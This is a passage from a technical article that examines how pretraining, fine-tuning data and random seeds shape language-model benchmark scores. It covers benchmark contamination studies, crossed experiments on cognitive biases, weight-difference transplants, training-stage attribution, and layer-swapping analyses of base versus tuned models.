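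Linearity can hold only over part of the range, since no score can go below 0 or above 100. The assumption that the sources are independent is a more serious problem. Fixing the base model removes confounding by pretraining, but not by the people who do the tuning. A skilled team may use both good instruction data and good mathematics data, and its models would then do well on both tests even if neither ability affected the other. The method's guarantees don't exclude this possibility, because they assume that the first step has found independent sources.

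The label "instruction-following" is also too specific. The factor is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, with weights of 0.93 for IFEval and 0.77 for MATH. Because the factor already includes a mathematics score, a link between the factor and mathematics is hard to interpret.

Jin and colleagues did test the arrow with an experiment. They fine-tuned base models on IFEval's own prompts, about 500 of them, with answers written by GPT-4. If better instruction-following improves mathematics, the MATH score should rise too. These are the results in per cent, with the leaderboard's average for instruction-tuned versions of each base, excluding those specialised in mathematics:

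| Base model | IFEval: base | IFEval: trained on its prompts | IFEval: average tuned model | MATH: base | MATH: trained on IFEval prompts | MATH: average tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 50 | 53 | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 50 | 61 | 23 | 28 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 | 55 | 82 | 29 | 32 | 55 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 | 63 | 57 | 13 | 12 | 17 |

The mathematics score rose by 5 and 3 points for the two Qwen models and did not rise for Llama. The arrow's fitted weights are 0.27 for Llama-3-8B, 0.59 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.54 for Qwen2.5-14B. If the factor were the IFEval score itself, Llama's 38-point rise should have added 0.27 × 38, or about 10 points, in mathematics, and the predicted gain for each Qwen model is also about 10. The calculation is rough because the factor isn't identical to IFEval, and training on a test's own prompts can raise its score without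 improving the ability it is meant to measure. Still, the experiment modestly supports the arrow for Qwen and doesn't support it for Llama.

As Jin and colleagues acknowledge, the Qwen gains may also reflect better-formatted answers instead of better mathematics.

### Test items in other words

Released models also have hidden differences in how much of a test was in their training data. Developers try to remove test questions from this data by searching for matching strings of text. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for semantic duplicates that such searches miss. They define these as training items that teach a model enough to solve a test item despite being worded differently. For example, one task in the MBPP benchmark is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the Olmo 3 corpus contains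 a function that does this with different variable names and a different method.

They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. A program found the training items most similar to each test item, and a language model then judged whether they were duplicates. Every problem in MBPP had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of those for CodeForces and 0.6% of those for MBPP.

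To test whether training on duplicates of test items raises scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Training on texts that were similar to the test items but not duplicates barely changed accuracy.

The score on TrueDetective, a related benchmark, stayed flat as well. Spiesberger and colleagues call such gains shallow generalisation, because the model gets better at one benchmark, including on items it never saw, but not at the wider skill. TrueDetective is a weak control, though, since Olmo 3 scores 28% on it and random guessing scores about 24%.

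In another experiment, they limited duplicates to 4 in every 10,000 training items, their estimate of the natural rate. Accuracy on unseen MuSR items still rose by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. Their search had found no natural duplicates of MuSR, so the experiment shows how much contamination at a realistic rate could raise scores, but it doesn't measure how much contamination has inflated Olmo 3's actual MuSR score.

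The duplicate test problems were in the post-training data as well as the pretraining data. A tuned model can therefore outscore its own base model on a coding test partly because the tuning data contained reworded versions of the test's problems. Comparing models within one family doesn't remove this error, because the tuning data itself adds duplicates.

### Leaks that reappear after fine-tuning

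Contamination from pretraining can also distort a comparison between a base model and its tuned version. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued pretraining four small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models on 25 billion tokens. They trained each model twice, once with five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test items added to the first 2 billion tokens and once without. They then gave both versions the same post-training on clean data, either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

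The contaminated models' scores jumped when they were trained on the test items, but the advantage had almost vanished by the end of pretraining. After post-training, the contaminated versions led again, by more than 2 points in nearly every case and by as much as 4 in the smallest model. Anyone who tested only the base models would have concluded that the contamination no longer affected scores.

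For a contaminated model,

measured gain from tuning = gain of a clean model + (lead after tuning − lead before tuning)

where "lead" is the contaminated version's advantage over the clean one. With a lead of about zero before tuning and 3 points after, a before-and-after comparison would overstate the gain by 3 points, although the base model is the right one and the tuning data are clean. The 3 points are an interaction between the leak and the tuning.

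Supervised fine-tuning brought back an advantage only on the leaked tests, while reinforcement learning also produced a smaller advantage on GSMPlus and HumanEval, which had not leaked. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign of more general learning. HumanEval is the better evidence for that, because GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K questions, some of which may be close to semantic duplicates of the leaked ones. The error bars also leave out variation between training runs, which could matter for differences of 2 to 4 points.

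### Holding the base model fixed

Leaderboard scores are more useful for comparing models that share a base. In Jin and colleagues' table, the average instruction-tuned model scores 41 points higher on IFEval than its base for Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, 28 points higher for Qwen2.5-7B, and 46 points higher for Qwen2.5-14B. When they adjusted for pretraining compute and estimated one average effect of fine-tuning across families, it was only 13.9 points. The two calculations don't measure quite the same thing, because the second can include models tuned for purposes other than following instructions. But a reader who saw only the 13.9 figure would badly underestimate the gain from instruction tuning for any of these four bases.

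Jin and colleagues warn that the average is a causal effect only if different bases received similar kinds of tuning, an assumption they consider hard to defend. If people who care about mathematics prefer to tune Qwen, for instance, Qwen will seem to gain more in mathematics from tuning in general.

Estimates within a family have a selection problem too, since people are more likely to upload a tuned model that turned out well. The 41-point gain for Llama-3-8B comes from tuning that someone thought worth publishing, so a company tuning the same base on its own data might gain much less.

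Correlations can still suggest what to test. In Jin and colleagues' data, a curve based on pretraining compute and whether a model was tuned explains 57% of the variation in BBH scores but only 36% for IFEval. Tuning models directly on BBH brought only marginal gains. Perhaps general reasoning depends mostly on the scale of pretraining, while instruction-following depends more on the choice of tuning data. To test this, one team would have to tune several base models on the same sets of data, so that a model's popularity no longer affects which tuning it gets.

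## How can pretraining, fine-tuning data and chance be separated?

To separate the effects of the base model and the tuning data, a team can take two base models, A and B, and two tuning datasets, 1 and 2, and train all four combinations. Researchers call this a crossed experiment. Write A1 for the score of base A after tuning on dataset 1, and so on. Then

effect of the base = (A1 + A2)/2 − (B1 + B2)/2

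effect of the data = (A1 + B1)/2 − (A2 + B2)/2

interaction = (A1 − A2) − (B1 − B2)

Chance affects all four scores too. A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of any added weights. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce different models, so a gap between A1 and A2 could be due to chance. Training each combination with several seeds shows how much the scores vary when the base and the data stay the same.

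### Twelve models and 32 biases

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used this design to trace cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational choice. For example, a model that shows a framing effect might choose a treatment with a 90% survival rate over one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two are equivalent.

Itzhak and colleagues tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, on each of two datasets, Tulu 2 and Flan, with three seeds, which made twelve models. Tulu 2 is built around conversations between a user and an assistant, and Flan consists of single instructions with answers. The original developers had tuned OLMo on Tulu 2 and T5 on Flan, and those two models showed some biases in opposite directions.

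Itzhak and colleagues scored every model on 32 biases by comparing its answers to two versions of a question. In a test of anchoring, the model decides what share of a company's testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol. In one version, it is first asked whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The score is positive if mentioning that number raises the answers. Scores run from −1 to 1, and they treat scores within 0.088 of zero as noise.

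Three of the biases show how differently the results can turn out. Each cell gives the scores for the three seeds:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu 2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu 2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias on valid arguments | −0.14, −0.26, −0.20 | −0.31, −0.31, −0.06 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.09, 0.11, 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.12, 0.15, 0.31 | −0.07, −0.03, −0.16 | 0.30, 0.02, 0.19 | 0.01, −0.05, −0.02 |
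| Status quo bias | −0.53, −0.44, 0.27 | 0.02, 0.03, −0.02 | 0.04, −0.04, −0.06 | −0.01, 0.05, 0.52 |

Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, depends on the base model. All six OLMo models have negative scores and all six T5 models have positive ones, whatever their tuning data. Loss aversion depends on the tuning data, since every model tuned on Tulu 2 scores higher than every model tuned on Flan. Status quo bias depends mostly on the random seed, so a single run of training OLMo on Tulu 2 could have shown a strong bias in either direction.

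### How much was chance

Itzhak and colleagues describe the variation between seeds as moderate, and slightly larger than the variation on MMLU, a knowledge test. Their standard deviation across seeds averages between 0.08 and 0.13, depending on the combination of base model and fine-tuning data. That is about as large as the smallest score they count as a bias.

The same results, across the twelve models and 32 biases, give a rough breakdown of the variation in scores: about 56% comes from differences between seeds, 20% from the base model, 13% from the tuning data, and 11% from the interaction between base model and data. Seed noise inflates each of the last three figures by about 7 points, because the averages cover only three noisy runs. Subtracting it leaves about 13% for the base model, 6% for the data and 4% for the interaction. The base model therefore mattered roughly twice as much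 as the tuning data, but less than chance.

These percentages apply only to this set of models. If one dataset had consisted of chess games, the share due to the data would probably have been larger.

### Grouping the models

Itzhak and colleagues compared the two influences by clustering. They treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and checked whether models with the same base lie closer together than models with the same tuning data. Their main measure, the silhouette score, uses a model's average distance a from its own group and its average distance b from the other group:

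silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

The average over all models is close to 1 if the groups are far apart and close to 0 if they overlap. A finer version of the test used 200 scores for most biases, one for each scenario.

| How the models are grouped | One score per bias | One score per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| By tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
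| By an algorithm that sees no labels | 0.104 | 0.052 |

Grouping by base model works better than grouping by tuning data on both versions, and at least as well as an algorithm that picks its own two groups. But the groups overlap heavily. Models with the same base are 1.18 apart on average, 11% less than the 1.33 between models with different bases. For tuning data, the difference is 4%. In the finer version, grouping by tuning data also does significantly better than chance, so the tuning data had a detectable effect.

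As a check, Itzhak and colleagues repeated the analysis on six models that other teams had made from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B by tuning on Tulu 2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. Grouping the models by base gave a silhouette score of 0.096, and grouping them by data gave 0.014, which agrees well with the main result. However, there are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so even a perfect match with the base models would occur by chance one time in ten. The datasets were also unevenly divided between the bases, since two of the three Llama models used ShareGPT and two of the three Mistral models used Tulu 2.

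### Does pretraining dominate?

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main cause of these biases and that fine-tuning makes only minor adjustments. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that swapping one base model for the other changed the biases more than swapping one fine-tuning dataset for the other.

The crossing includes only tuned models, so it can't measure the effect of tuning itself. Before tuning, belief bias on valid arguments was 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. In the developers' own tuned versions, it was −0.32 for OLMo and 0.50 for T5. Neither base model showed the bias, tuning brought it out in both, and the base model determined its direction. One could attribute the bias to pretraining because it determined the direction, or to tuning because the bias appeared only afterwards.

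The MMLU scores of the same models show the problem more clearly. T5 scored 23.0% before tuning, about what guessing would give, and between 46% and 51% after tuning on either dataset. OLMo went from 28.6% to between 45% and 47%. The choice of dataset made little difference, but tuning about doubled T5's score.

OLMo and T5 also differ in more than their pretraining. T5 has a different architecture, in which one network reads the input and another writes the output, and it has 4 billion more parameters. Itzhak and colleagues also kept most of each base model's original fine-tuning settings, so OLMo trained for about 5,500 steps and T5 for about 16,000, with different batch sizes and text lengths. The measured effect of the base model includes all these differences. The Llama and Mistral models are much more alike in design, so architecture is a less likely explanation there, but two pairs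 of base models are still a very small sample.

LoRA may also have affected the result. Itzhak and colleagues used it to save computation, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. They checked that this setup recovered at least 85% of the original gain on MMLU, but it recovered much less of the biases. The developers' Flan-T5 scores 0.50 for belief bias, 0.86 for status quo bias and 0.90 for in-group bias, while the three LoRA versions average 0.10, 0.19 and 0.19. Across all the biases, the LoRA averages correlate with the originals at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Lighter tuning probably leaves a model closer to its base, which would make the base look more important. The Llama and Mistral models were fully fine-tuned and still grouped by base, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

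### The same design for instruction-following

Instruction tuning aims directly at instruction-following, whereas cognitive biases are side effects of training, so there is little reason to expect the same balance between base and data. A crossed experiment on instruction-following would need an untuned version and two tuned versions of each base, several seeds, and scores on both IFEval and a test of answer quality. The effect of the data would show whether one dataset teaches constraints better than another on either base, and the interaction would show, for instance, whether tuning adds less to a base already trained on conversations.

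Hewitt and colleagues' single-task experiments come close to this design. They tuned Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B on the same five narrow datasets. Win rates differed by up to 24 points between datasets but by at most 7 points between the two bases on the same dataset, so the data mattered more than the base in these experiments. However, the scoring favours that result, because each model was compared with a tuned version of its own base, which cancels much of any difference between the bases.

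*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) describes a much larger project that tuned various base models on various datasets. Its preliminary runs show that many other settings can affect the outcome. The researchers tuned one base model, Llama-3-8B, on six datasets of about 1,000 examples each, trying 96 combinations of learning rate, batch size, weight decay and training method (LoRA or full tuning). They saved a model after each of ten passes through the data and tested all 5,760 on MMLU and MT-Bench. A crossed experiment that uses one learning rate throughout may understate the performance of whichever base model that rate suits least.

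### Combining two models' probabilities

Researchers can also mix stages from different models by transplant, which takes less compute than training a new combination. They extract the change that tuning made to one model and apply it to another.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, did this with the models' output probabilities. For each possible next token, their method computes

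log p = log p(large base) + [log p(small tuned) − log p(small base)] + constant

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The bracket is the change that tuning made to the small model. If all the models are the same size, the base terms cancel and the formula returns the ordinary tuned model.

**With invented numbers**, suppose that the question is where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, and only three answers are possible:

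| Answer | Large base | Small base | Small tuned | Tuned ÷ base | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (correct) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 1.96 | 0.78 |
| Boston | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 1.96 | 0.20 |
| 1955 (his year of birth) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Tuning has taught the small model to answer with a place, but not which place. The large base model favours the right city over the wrong one but still puts most of its probability on the year. The combination answers with the right city.

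Mitchell and colleagues tested three model families, with small models of 7 billion parameters and large ones of up to 180 billion. GPT-4 judged the answers to everyday requests and to questions from a Reddit forum. On a scale where the small tuned model scores 0 and the large tuned model scores 1, small-scale tuning on a large base scored nearly 0.7 for factual accuracy. The reverse, large-scale tuning on a small base, improved helpfulness more than accuracy. These results fit the superficial alignment hypothesis.

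The accuracy scores are noisy, though. On 100 answers, GPT-4 and human annotators agreed 61% of the time about whether an answer contained any error. Mitchell and colleagues had picked a model that made errors in about half its answers, so random guessing would have produced about 50% agreement. They examined 30 of the disagreements and judged GPT-4 correct in 77% of them.

The experiment also varied only scale. Even the small base had finished pretraining, so the results don't show what tuning could do without it.

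### Adding a difference in weights

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, transplanted the weights themselves. They subtracted the weights of Llama-2's base model from those of its chat version and added the difference to a Llama-2 base that they had pretrained further on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese:

chat vector = weights(chat) − weights(base)

new model = weights(base after Chinese pretraining) + chat vector

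The new model had no instruction tuning in Chinese, yet GPT-4 rated its answers to 80 translated questions 7.03 out of 10 on average. The same Chinese base scored 6.13 after ordinary tuning on about 80,000 Chinese instructions with responses. A model made with both methods scored 7.37. When Huang and colleagues instead gave the chat model the Chinese pretraining and tuning, it scored 6.46, so the order of the stages mattered.

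These scores don't include the Chinese base model without tuning or the vector, so they don't show how much the vector added. Other results show that the vector transferred more than a tendency to answer. With the vector added, another Chinese model replied in Chinese to only 65% of the questions and 21% of a set of safety prompts. Its other replies were often in English, the main language of Llama-2's tuning. Halving the vector raised the Chinese share for the questions to 100% but lowered the quality score from 7.07 to 4.61.

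Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, later swapped such differences between two versions of Llama with 8 billion parameters. They included the untuned models, which turns the transplant into something close to a crossed experiment:

| Base model | Tuning difference added | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 | None | 34.5 | 17.3 |
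| Llama 3.0 | From 3.0 (the official tuned model) | 76.6 | 28.8 |
| Llama 3.0 | From 3.1 | 76.6 | 44.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | None | 36.4 | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | From 3.0 | 83.3 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | From 3.1 (the official tuned model) | 80.5 | 50.3 |

On IFEval, applying either tuning to either base raised the score by 42 to 47 points, while changing the base under the same tuning changed it by at most 7. The official Llama 3.1 model scores 21.5 points higher on MATH than its predecessor, and most of that improvement evidently came from post-training. Putting the new tuning on the old base gains 15.9 of those points, while putting the old tuning on the new base gains 1.1.

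There is only one model for each combination, so we can't tell how much the results vary between random seeds. The two base models are also closely related, which keeps the effect of the base small and makes the transplant likely to work.

### When a transplant fails

Subtracting and adding weights makes sense only if the same weight does a similar job in both models. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues tested this on checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B. They tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and then added each tuning difference to the other checkpoints. These are some of the GSM8K scores:

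| Checkpoint | Untuned | Tuned directly | With the early difference | With the end-of-web difference | With the final difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in web pretraining | 13.2 | 45.1 | – | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| End of web pretraining | 24.4 | 60.4 | 32.0 | – | 24.0 |
| End of mid-training (final) | 65.5 | 75.5 | 19.6 | 70.3 | – |

Adding the early difference to the final checkpoint cut its score from 65.5% to 19.6%. The checkpoint from the end of web pretraining did not improve when given the final difference, although tuning it directly raised its score to 60.4%. A failed transplant is therefore no evidence that a base model lacks what the tuning needs. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues found that transplants work best between checkpoints whose weights are close.

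The two directly tuned models in the lower rows also show a negative interaction. Tuning added 36.0 points before mid-training but only 10.0 points after it, because mid-training and tuning had partly the same effect.

The models must also have weight matrices of the same shapes. For releases with different numbers of layers, *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) suggests removing layers from the deeper model or repeating the last block of the shallower one. Mitchell and colleagues' method avoids the problem because it combines only probabilities, but it needs three models running at once.

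### Estimating the effect of a skipped stage

Crossed experiments and transplants compare different models, but an auditor may want to know what one stage did to one particular model, without retraining it. Zhang and colleagues derived an estimate of this effect from the records of a single training run. The effect is Y(1) − Y(0), the model's score with the stage minus its score without it. The outcome Y is a score γ computed from the final weights, such as the log probability of the correct answer. Y(0) is unknown because skipping an update would have changed every later one.

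Their estimate starts with a single update. Let δ be the difference in weights between the real run and an imaginary run that skips this update, and let m be the difference in momentum, a running total of past gradients that the optimiser uses to smooth its steps. Just after the update, both differences are known exactly from the records. At each later step k, they change roughly as follows:

mₖ₊₁ = (Hₖ + λ) · δₖ + μ · mₖ

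δₖ₊₁ = δₖ − ηₖ · mₖ₊₁

Here η is the learning rate, μ sets how much momentum carries over, and λ is the weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the gradient changes when the weights move a little. Later training tends to undo the difference in directions where the loss curves steeply, but the difference persists in directions where the loss is flat.

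These equations are a first-order approximation. They take H from the real run, although the imaginary run would have passed through slightly different weights. After the last step, Zhang and colleagues convert the difference in weights into a difference in behaviour and add up the results for every update in the stage:

effect of one update ≈ (gradient of γ at the final weights) · δ at the end

effect of the stage ≈ sum of the effects of its updates

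The differences δ don't depend on the test question, so once they are known, estimating the effect on a new question takes only one gradient and a multiplication.

### Checking the estimate against retraining

Zhang and colleagues trained small image and text classifiers in three stages with different data, then retrained them with each stage left out. They compared the estimated effects with the real ones across test examples. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two match perfectly up to scale:

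| Task | Model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blonde hair in photographs | ResNet-18 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Enlarged hearts in chest X-rays | DenseNet-121 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Toxic comments | Gemma 3 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

On handwritten digits, the average correlation was 0.95. Zhang and colleagues also divided a training run on toxic comments into ten stages and estimated how much each had increased the model's response to words for a religious identity, a misleading clue to toxicity. As the estimates predicted, retraining without the three highest-scoring stages weakened this response, and retraining without the two stages with negative scores strengthened it.

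A high correlation shows that the estimate ranks test examples well, but the estimate can still get the size of the effect wrong. Measuring how much fine-tuning adds requires getting that size right.

### Where adding up the updates goes wrong

There is a reason to expect errors in size. Updates within a stage often do each other's work, and then the separate effects don't add up to the effect of the whole. **An invented example** with a single weight shows this. The weight starts at 0, its best value is 1, and each update closes 10% of the remaining gap. After ten updates it has reached

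1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.651

Skipping one of the ten updates leaves the weight at 0.613, so each update has an effect of about 0.039. The ten effects add up to 0.387, but skipping the whole stage would lower the weight by 0.651. With 50 updates, the individual effects add up to only 0.029, while the whole stage moves the weight by 0.995. Skipping any one of the 50 changes little because the other 49 make up for almost all of its effect.

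The first-order approximation is exact in this example, so all of the error comes from the summation. In the proof of their error bound, Zhang and colleagues instead add up all the stage's updates before carrying the total through the later stages. That version gives the right answer in the example, but it is not the published formula for the estimate.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that scores for single documents don't sum to the effect of a group. It distinguishes between removing data, reweighting it slightly and replacing it, since an estimate for one of these changes doesn't establish the effect of another. In one case it describes, researchers scored pretraining documents by their influence on a small model's toxicity. Removing the top-scoring 10% cut toxicity by at most 10%.

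### Removing all of pretraining

The error bound shows when the approximation itself can be trusted. In simplified form,

error ≤ constant × (total size of the stage's updates)² × e^(2 · η · Λ · steps from the start of the stage to the end)

where Λ measures how quickly two nearby training runs drift apart. The bound is small for a short, late stage with a low learning rate, which describes much fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues themselves write that early effects in unstable training are fundamentally hard to attribute.

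Pretraining is the hardest stage to remove using a local approximation around the finished model. Its updates turn random weights into a language model, so their total size is enormous, and it takes up nearly all of training. Without it, instruction tuning would start from a random network, where the gradients and curvature would have nothing in common with those of the real run. The approximation can't describe such a run. Zhang and colleagues started with a pretrained Gemma model and removed only stages of fine-tuning.

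The method is also hard to apply to large language models. The derivation assumes stochastic gradient descent with momentum, but developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant, which rescales the update for each weight and would need different equations. For 7 billion weights, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Zhang and colleagues reduce the computation by treating each layer separately or by tracking only LoRA weights, but the largest language model in their timing tests had 410 million parameters. The score γ also has to change smoothly with the weights, so it can be the log probability of a good response but not an IFEval pass or a judge's verdict.

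Anyone with the checkpoint from before the last stage can test that stage's effect directly, without the estimate. The method is more useful for a middle stage, such as supervised fine-tuning that comes before preference training. Matlin and colleagues recommend comparing estimates of this kind with retraining on small models. For a middle stage of post-training, that would mean running the whole sequence on a small model with and without the stage, then checking whether the estimate matches the effect in both size and direction.

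## Can a model's internals show what fine-tuning changed?

Estimates of this kind measure how a training stage affects a final score. Researchers who have the weights of both a base model and its tuned version can also compare the two models' internal computations and look for where in the network they start to differ.

At each layer, a language model computes an internal state (a long list of numbers) for every token, and the next layer takes those states as input. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights but not its architecture, so a state from the fine-tuned model can replace the corresponding state in the original model, or vice versa.

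This makes activation patching possible. Researchers run both models on the same text and record their states. They then rerun one model, replacing its states at a chosen layer with the other model's, and measure how the output changes. They can replace the states of all tokens or only some, such as those in the question.

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, compared the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B on 80 pairs of responses, using human preferences to identify the preferred response in each pair. For each pair, Chaudhury measured the log probability of the preferred response minus that of the other. Putting the tuned model's internal states into the base model raised this difference, mainly in the middle layers, and Chaudhury concludes that alignment is localised there.

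One pair of small models is limited evidence for that conclusion. The experiment shows that the base model's later layers can use the tuned model's middle states, but it does not test whether the tuned model's later layers need them.

### Four combinations of early and late layers

Zhou (2026) adds the missing comparison in *Same Targets, Different Computation* by splitting a base model and its fine-tuned version at the same layer, about 60% of the way through the network, and running all four combinations of early and late layers.

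The score for each combination compares two tokens. Both models start from the same prompt and always pick their most likely token, so the text is identical until they first disagree. At that point,

Y = logit of the tuned model's token − logit of the base model's token

A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before converting the scores to probabilities. One extra point of Y multiplies the odds in favour of the tuned model's token by about 2.7. The test then takes three subtractions:

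Δ_B = Y(base early, tuned late) − Y(base early, base late)

Δ_D = Y(tuned early, tuned late) − Y(tuned early, base late)

C = Δ_D − Δ_B

Δ_B is the effect of switching to the tuned late layers when the early layers come from the base model. Δ_D is the same effect when the early layers come from the tuned model, the base model's "descendant". C is the interaction between the early and late changes. It is near zero if the late changes work about equally well on either model's early-layer states, and positive if they work better on the tuned model's.

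**With invented numbers**, the four scores might be:

| | Base late layers | Tuned late layers |
|---|---|---|
| **Base early layers** | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| **Tuned early layers** | 0.1 | 2.5 |

Here Δ_B is 0.8, Δ_D is 2.4 and C is 1.6. Calculating down the columns also gives 1.6, because the tuned early layers add 1.1 points under the base late layers and 2.7 under the tuned late layers. A positive C is therefore equally good evidence that the late changes depend on the early ones, which is how Zhou describes it, and that the early changes depend on the late ones.

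Zhou ran the test on five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, with 600 prompts that covered conversation, formatting and safety. On average, the tuned late layers added 0.759 logits after base states and 2.439 after tuned states, so

C = 2.439 − 0.759 = 1.680

The tuned late layers multiplied the odds of the tuned model's token over its rival by about 2 when they received the base model's early states, and by about 11 when they received the tuned model's. Measured in logits, the effect with base states was less than a third of the effect with tuned states. C was positive in every pair, from 1.253 for Llama-3.1-8B to 2.534 for Mistral-7B.

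C stayed positive in all five pairs wherever Zhou cut the network between 40% of its depth and the last layer, although the average fell to 0.340 at the last layer. When the test compared tokens at randomly chosen later disagreements, the interaction was only 56% as large as at the first one, so the headline figure overstates the interaction at a typical disagreement.

The late layers might also do badly on base states only because tuning rotated the whole space of states. The other model's states would then look scrambled even though they held the same information. To test this, Zhou fitted the best rotation from one model's states to the other's on half of the prompts and applied it to the rest. C rose only from 1.609 to 1.615.

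A difference at one token can affect the whole answer. On GSM8K, Zhou found the first token where a base model and its tuned version meaningfully disagreed, forced one of the two choices, and let the tuned model continue. Meta's tuned Llama solved 74.9% of these problems when it continued from its own token and 71.7% when it continued from the base model's. But because the tuned model wrote the rest in both cases, the experiment doesn't show how a hybrid would write a full answer.

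### Seven models from one base

Zhou also compared seven models that different teams had tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, along with two controls that had further pretraining on specialised text. Zhou ran all nine on the same 1,400 prompts, with the cut at layer 19 of 32.

| Training after the Llama-3.1-8B base | C (logits) |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2, tuned on mathematics | −0.535 |
| Continued pretraining on code | −0.002 |
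| Continued pretraining on biomedical text | 0.018 |
| Tülu, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.458 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, tuned for reasoning | 1.391 |
| Meta's Instruct version | 1.570 |
| Hermes 3, a general assistant | 1.646 |
| Tülu, after preference training | 1.732 |
| Tülu, final version | 2.202 |

A larger change in the late layers does not always depend more on changes in the early ones. On mathematics prompts, OpenMath2's late layers added 3.430 logits when given the base model's states and 3.275 when given OpenMath2's own. The base model's early processing was therefore enough for the late layers to have their full effect, even without OpenMath2's training. This fits the idea that pretraining had already supplied much of what the mathematics tuning needed, at least for choosing the next token.

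The continued-pretraining controls are evidence against the idea that any further training produces a large interaction. Both models had learned something, since their errors in predicting new text from their own fields fell by nearly 5%. But the biomedical model reached an interaction of 0.283 on biomedical prompts, so the result also depends on the prompts used in the test.

These controls have two weaknesses. Zhou reports C for them but not Δ_B and Δ_D, so a C value near zero could mean either that the controls' late layers worked equally well on both kinds of state or that those layers hardly changed the output on these prompts. The controls' training runs were also much smaller than those used to produce a released assistant.

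Across the three Tülu rows, the value rises by 1.27 points after preference training and another 0.47 after reinforcement learning. Zhou does not treat these increases as the separate contributions of the two stages, because each checkpoint builds on the one before it. The value after preference training reflects supervised fine-tuning, preference training and how the two combined.

The subtraction has another problem. The test finds each checkpoint's first disagreement with the base model separately, so the Tülu rows can compare different tokens at different points in the text.

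A related experiment on arithmetic found no clear pattern for the later stages. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) transferred internal states between a checkpoint saved after supervised fine-tuning and the fully trained model. The states came from a matching problem with a different carried digit, and the experiment measured whether they moved the answer towards the wrong digit. To control for disruption from mixing checkpoints, it subtracted the effect of inserting the other checkpoint's states for the original problem. With 15 problem pairs, the results did not support the simple idea that later training had added a carry signal that only layers with the same training could use.

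### The same responses, requested in nonsense

Released models differ in too many ways to show why their interactions differ, so Zhou trained pairs of models that differed only in how the required form of answer was stated. Each training problem appeared with four required forms: plain text, the data formats JSON and XML, and the answer spelled backwards. Zhou trained one model in each pair on requirements written in ordinary language and the other on made-up codes, such as "::DAX::", each of which always stood for the same form.

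The two models trained on the same problems and target responses, with the same number of training steps and the same LoRA settings, and their weights changed by similar amounts. Zhou repeated this with three random seeds on two base models, using 1,928 examples each time. The test measured C at the first token of the required response.

| Base model and run | Ordinary language | Nonsense codes | Shift in C |
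|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, run 1 | 0.83 | 3.88 | 3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, run 2 | 0.37 | 9.87 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B, run 3 | 1.58 | 5.71 | 4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 1 | −4.55 | −2.45 | 2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 2 | −6.22 | −2.50 | 3.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 3 | −3.82 | 2.91 | 6.73 |

The average shift was 5.56 logits for Qwen and 4.18 for Llama. Every model produced the required form at least 99.8% of the time, so a test of outputs would have shown almost no difference between the two kinds of training.

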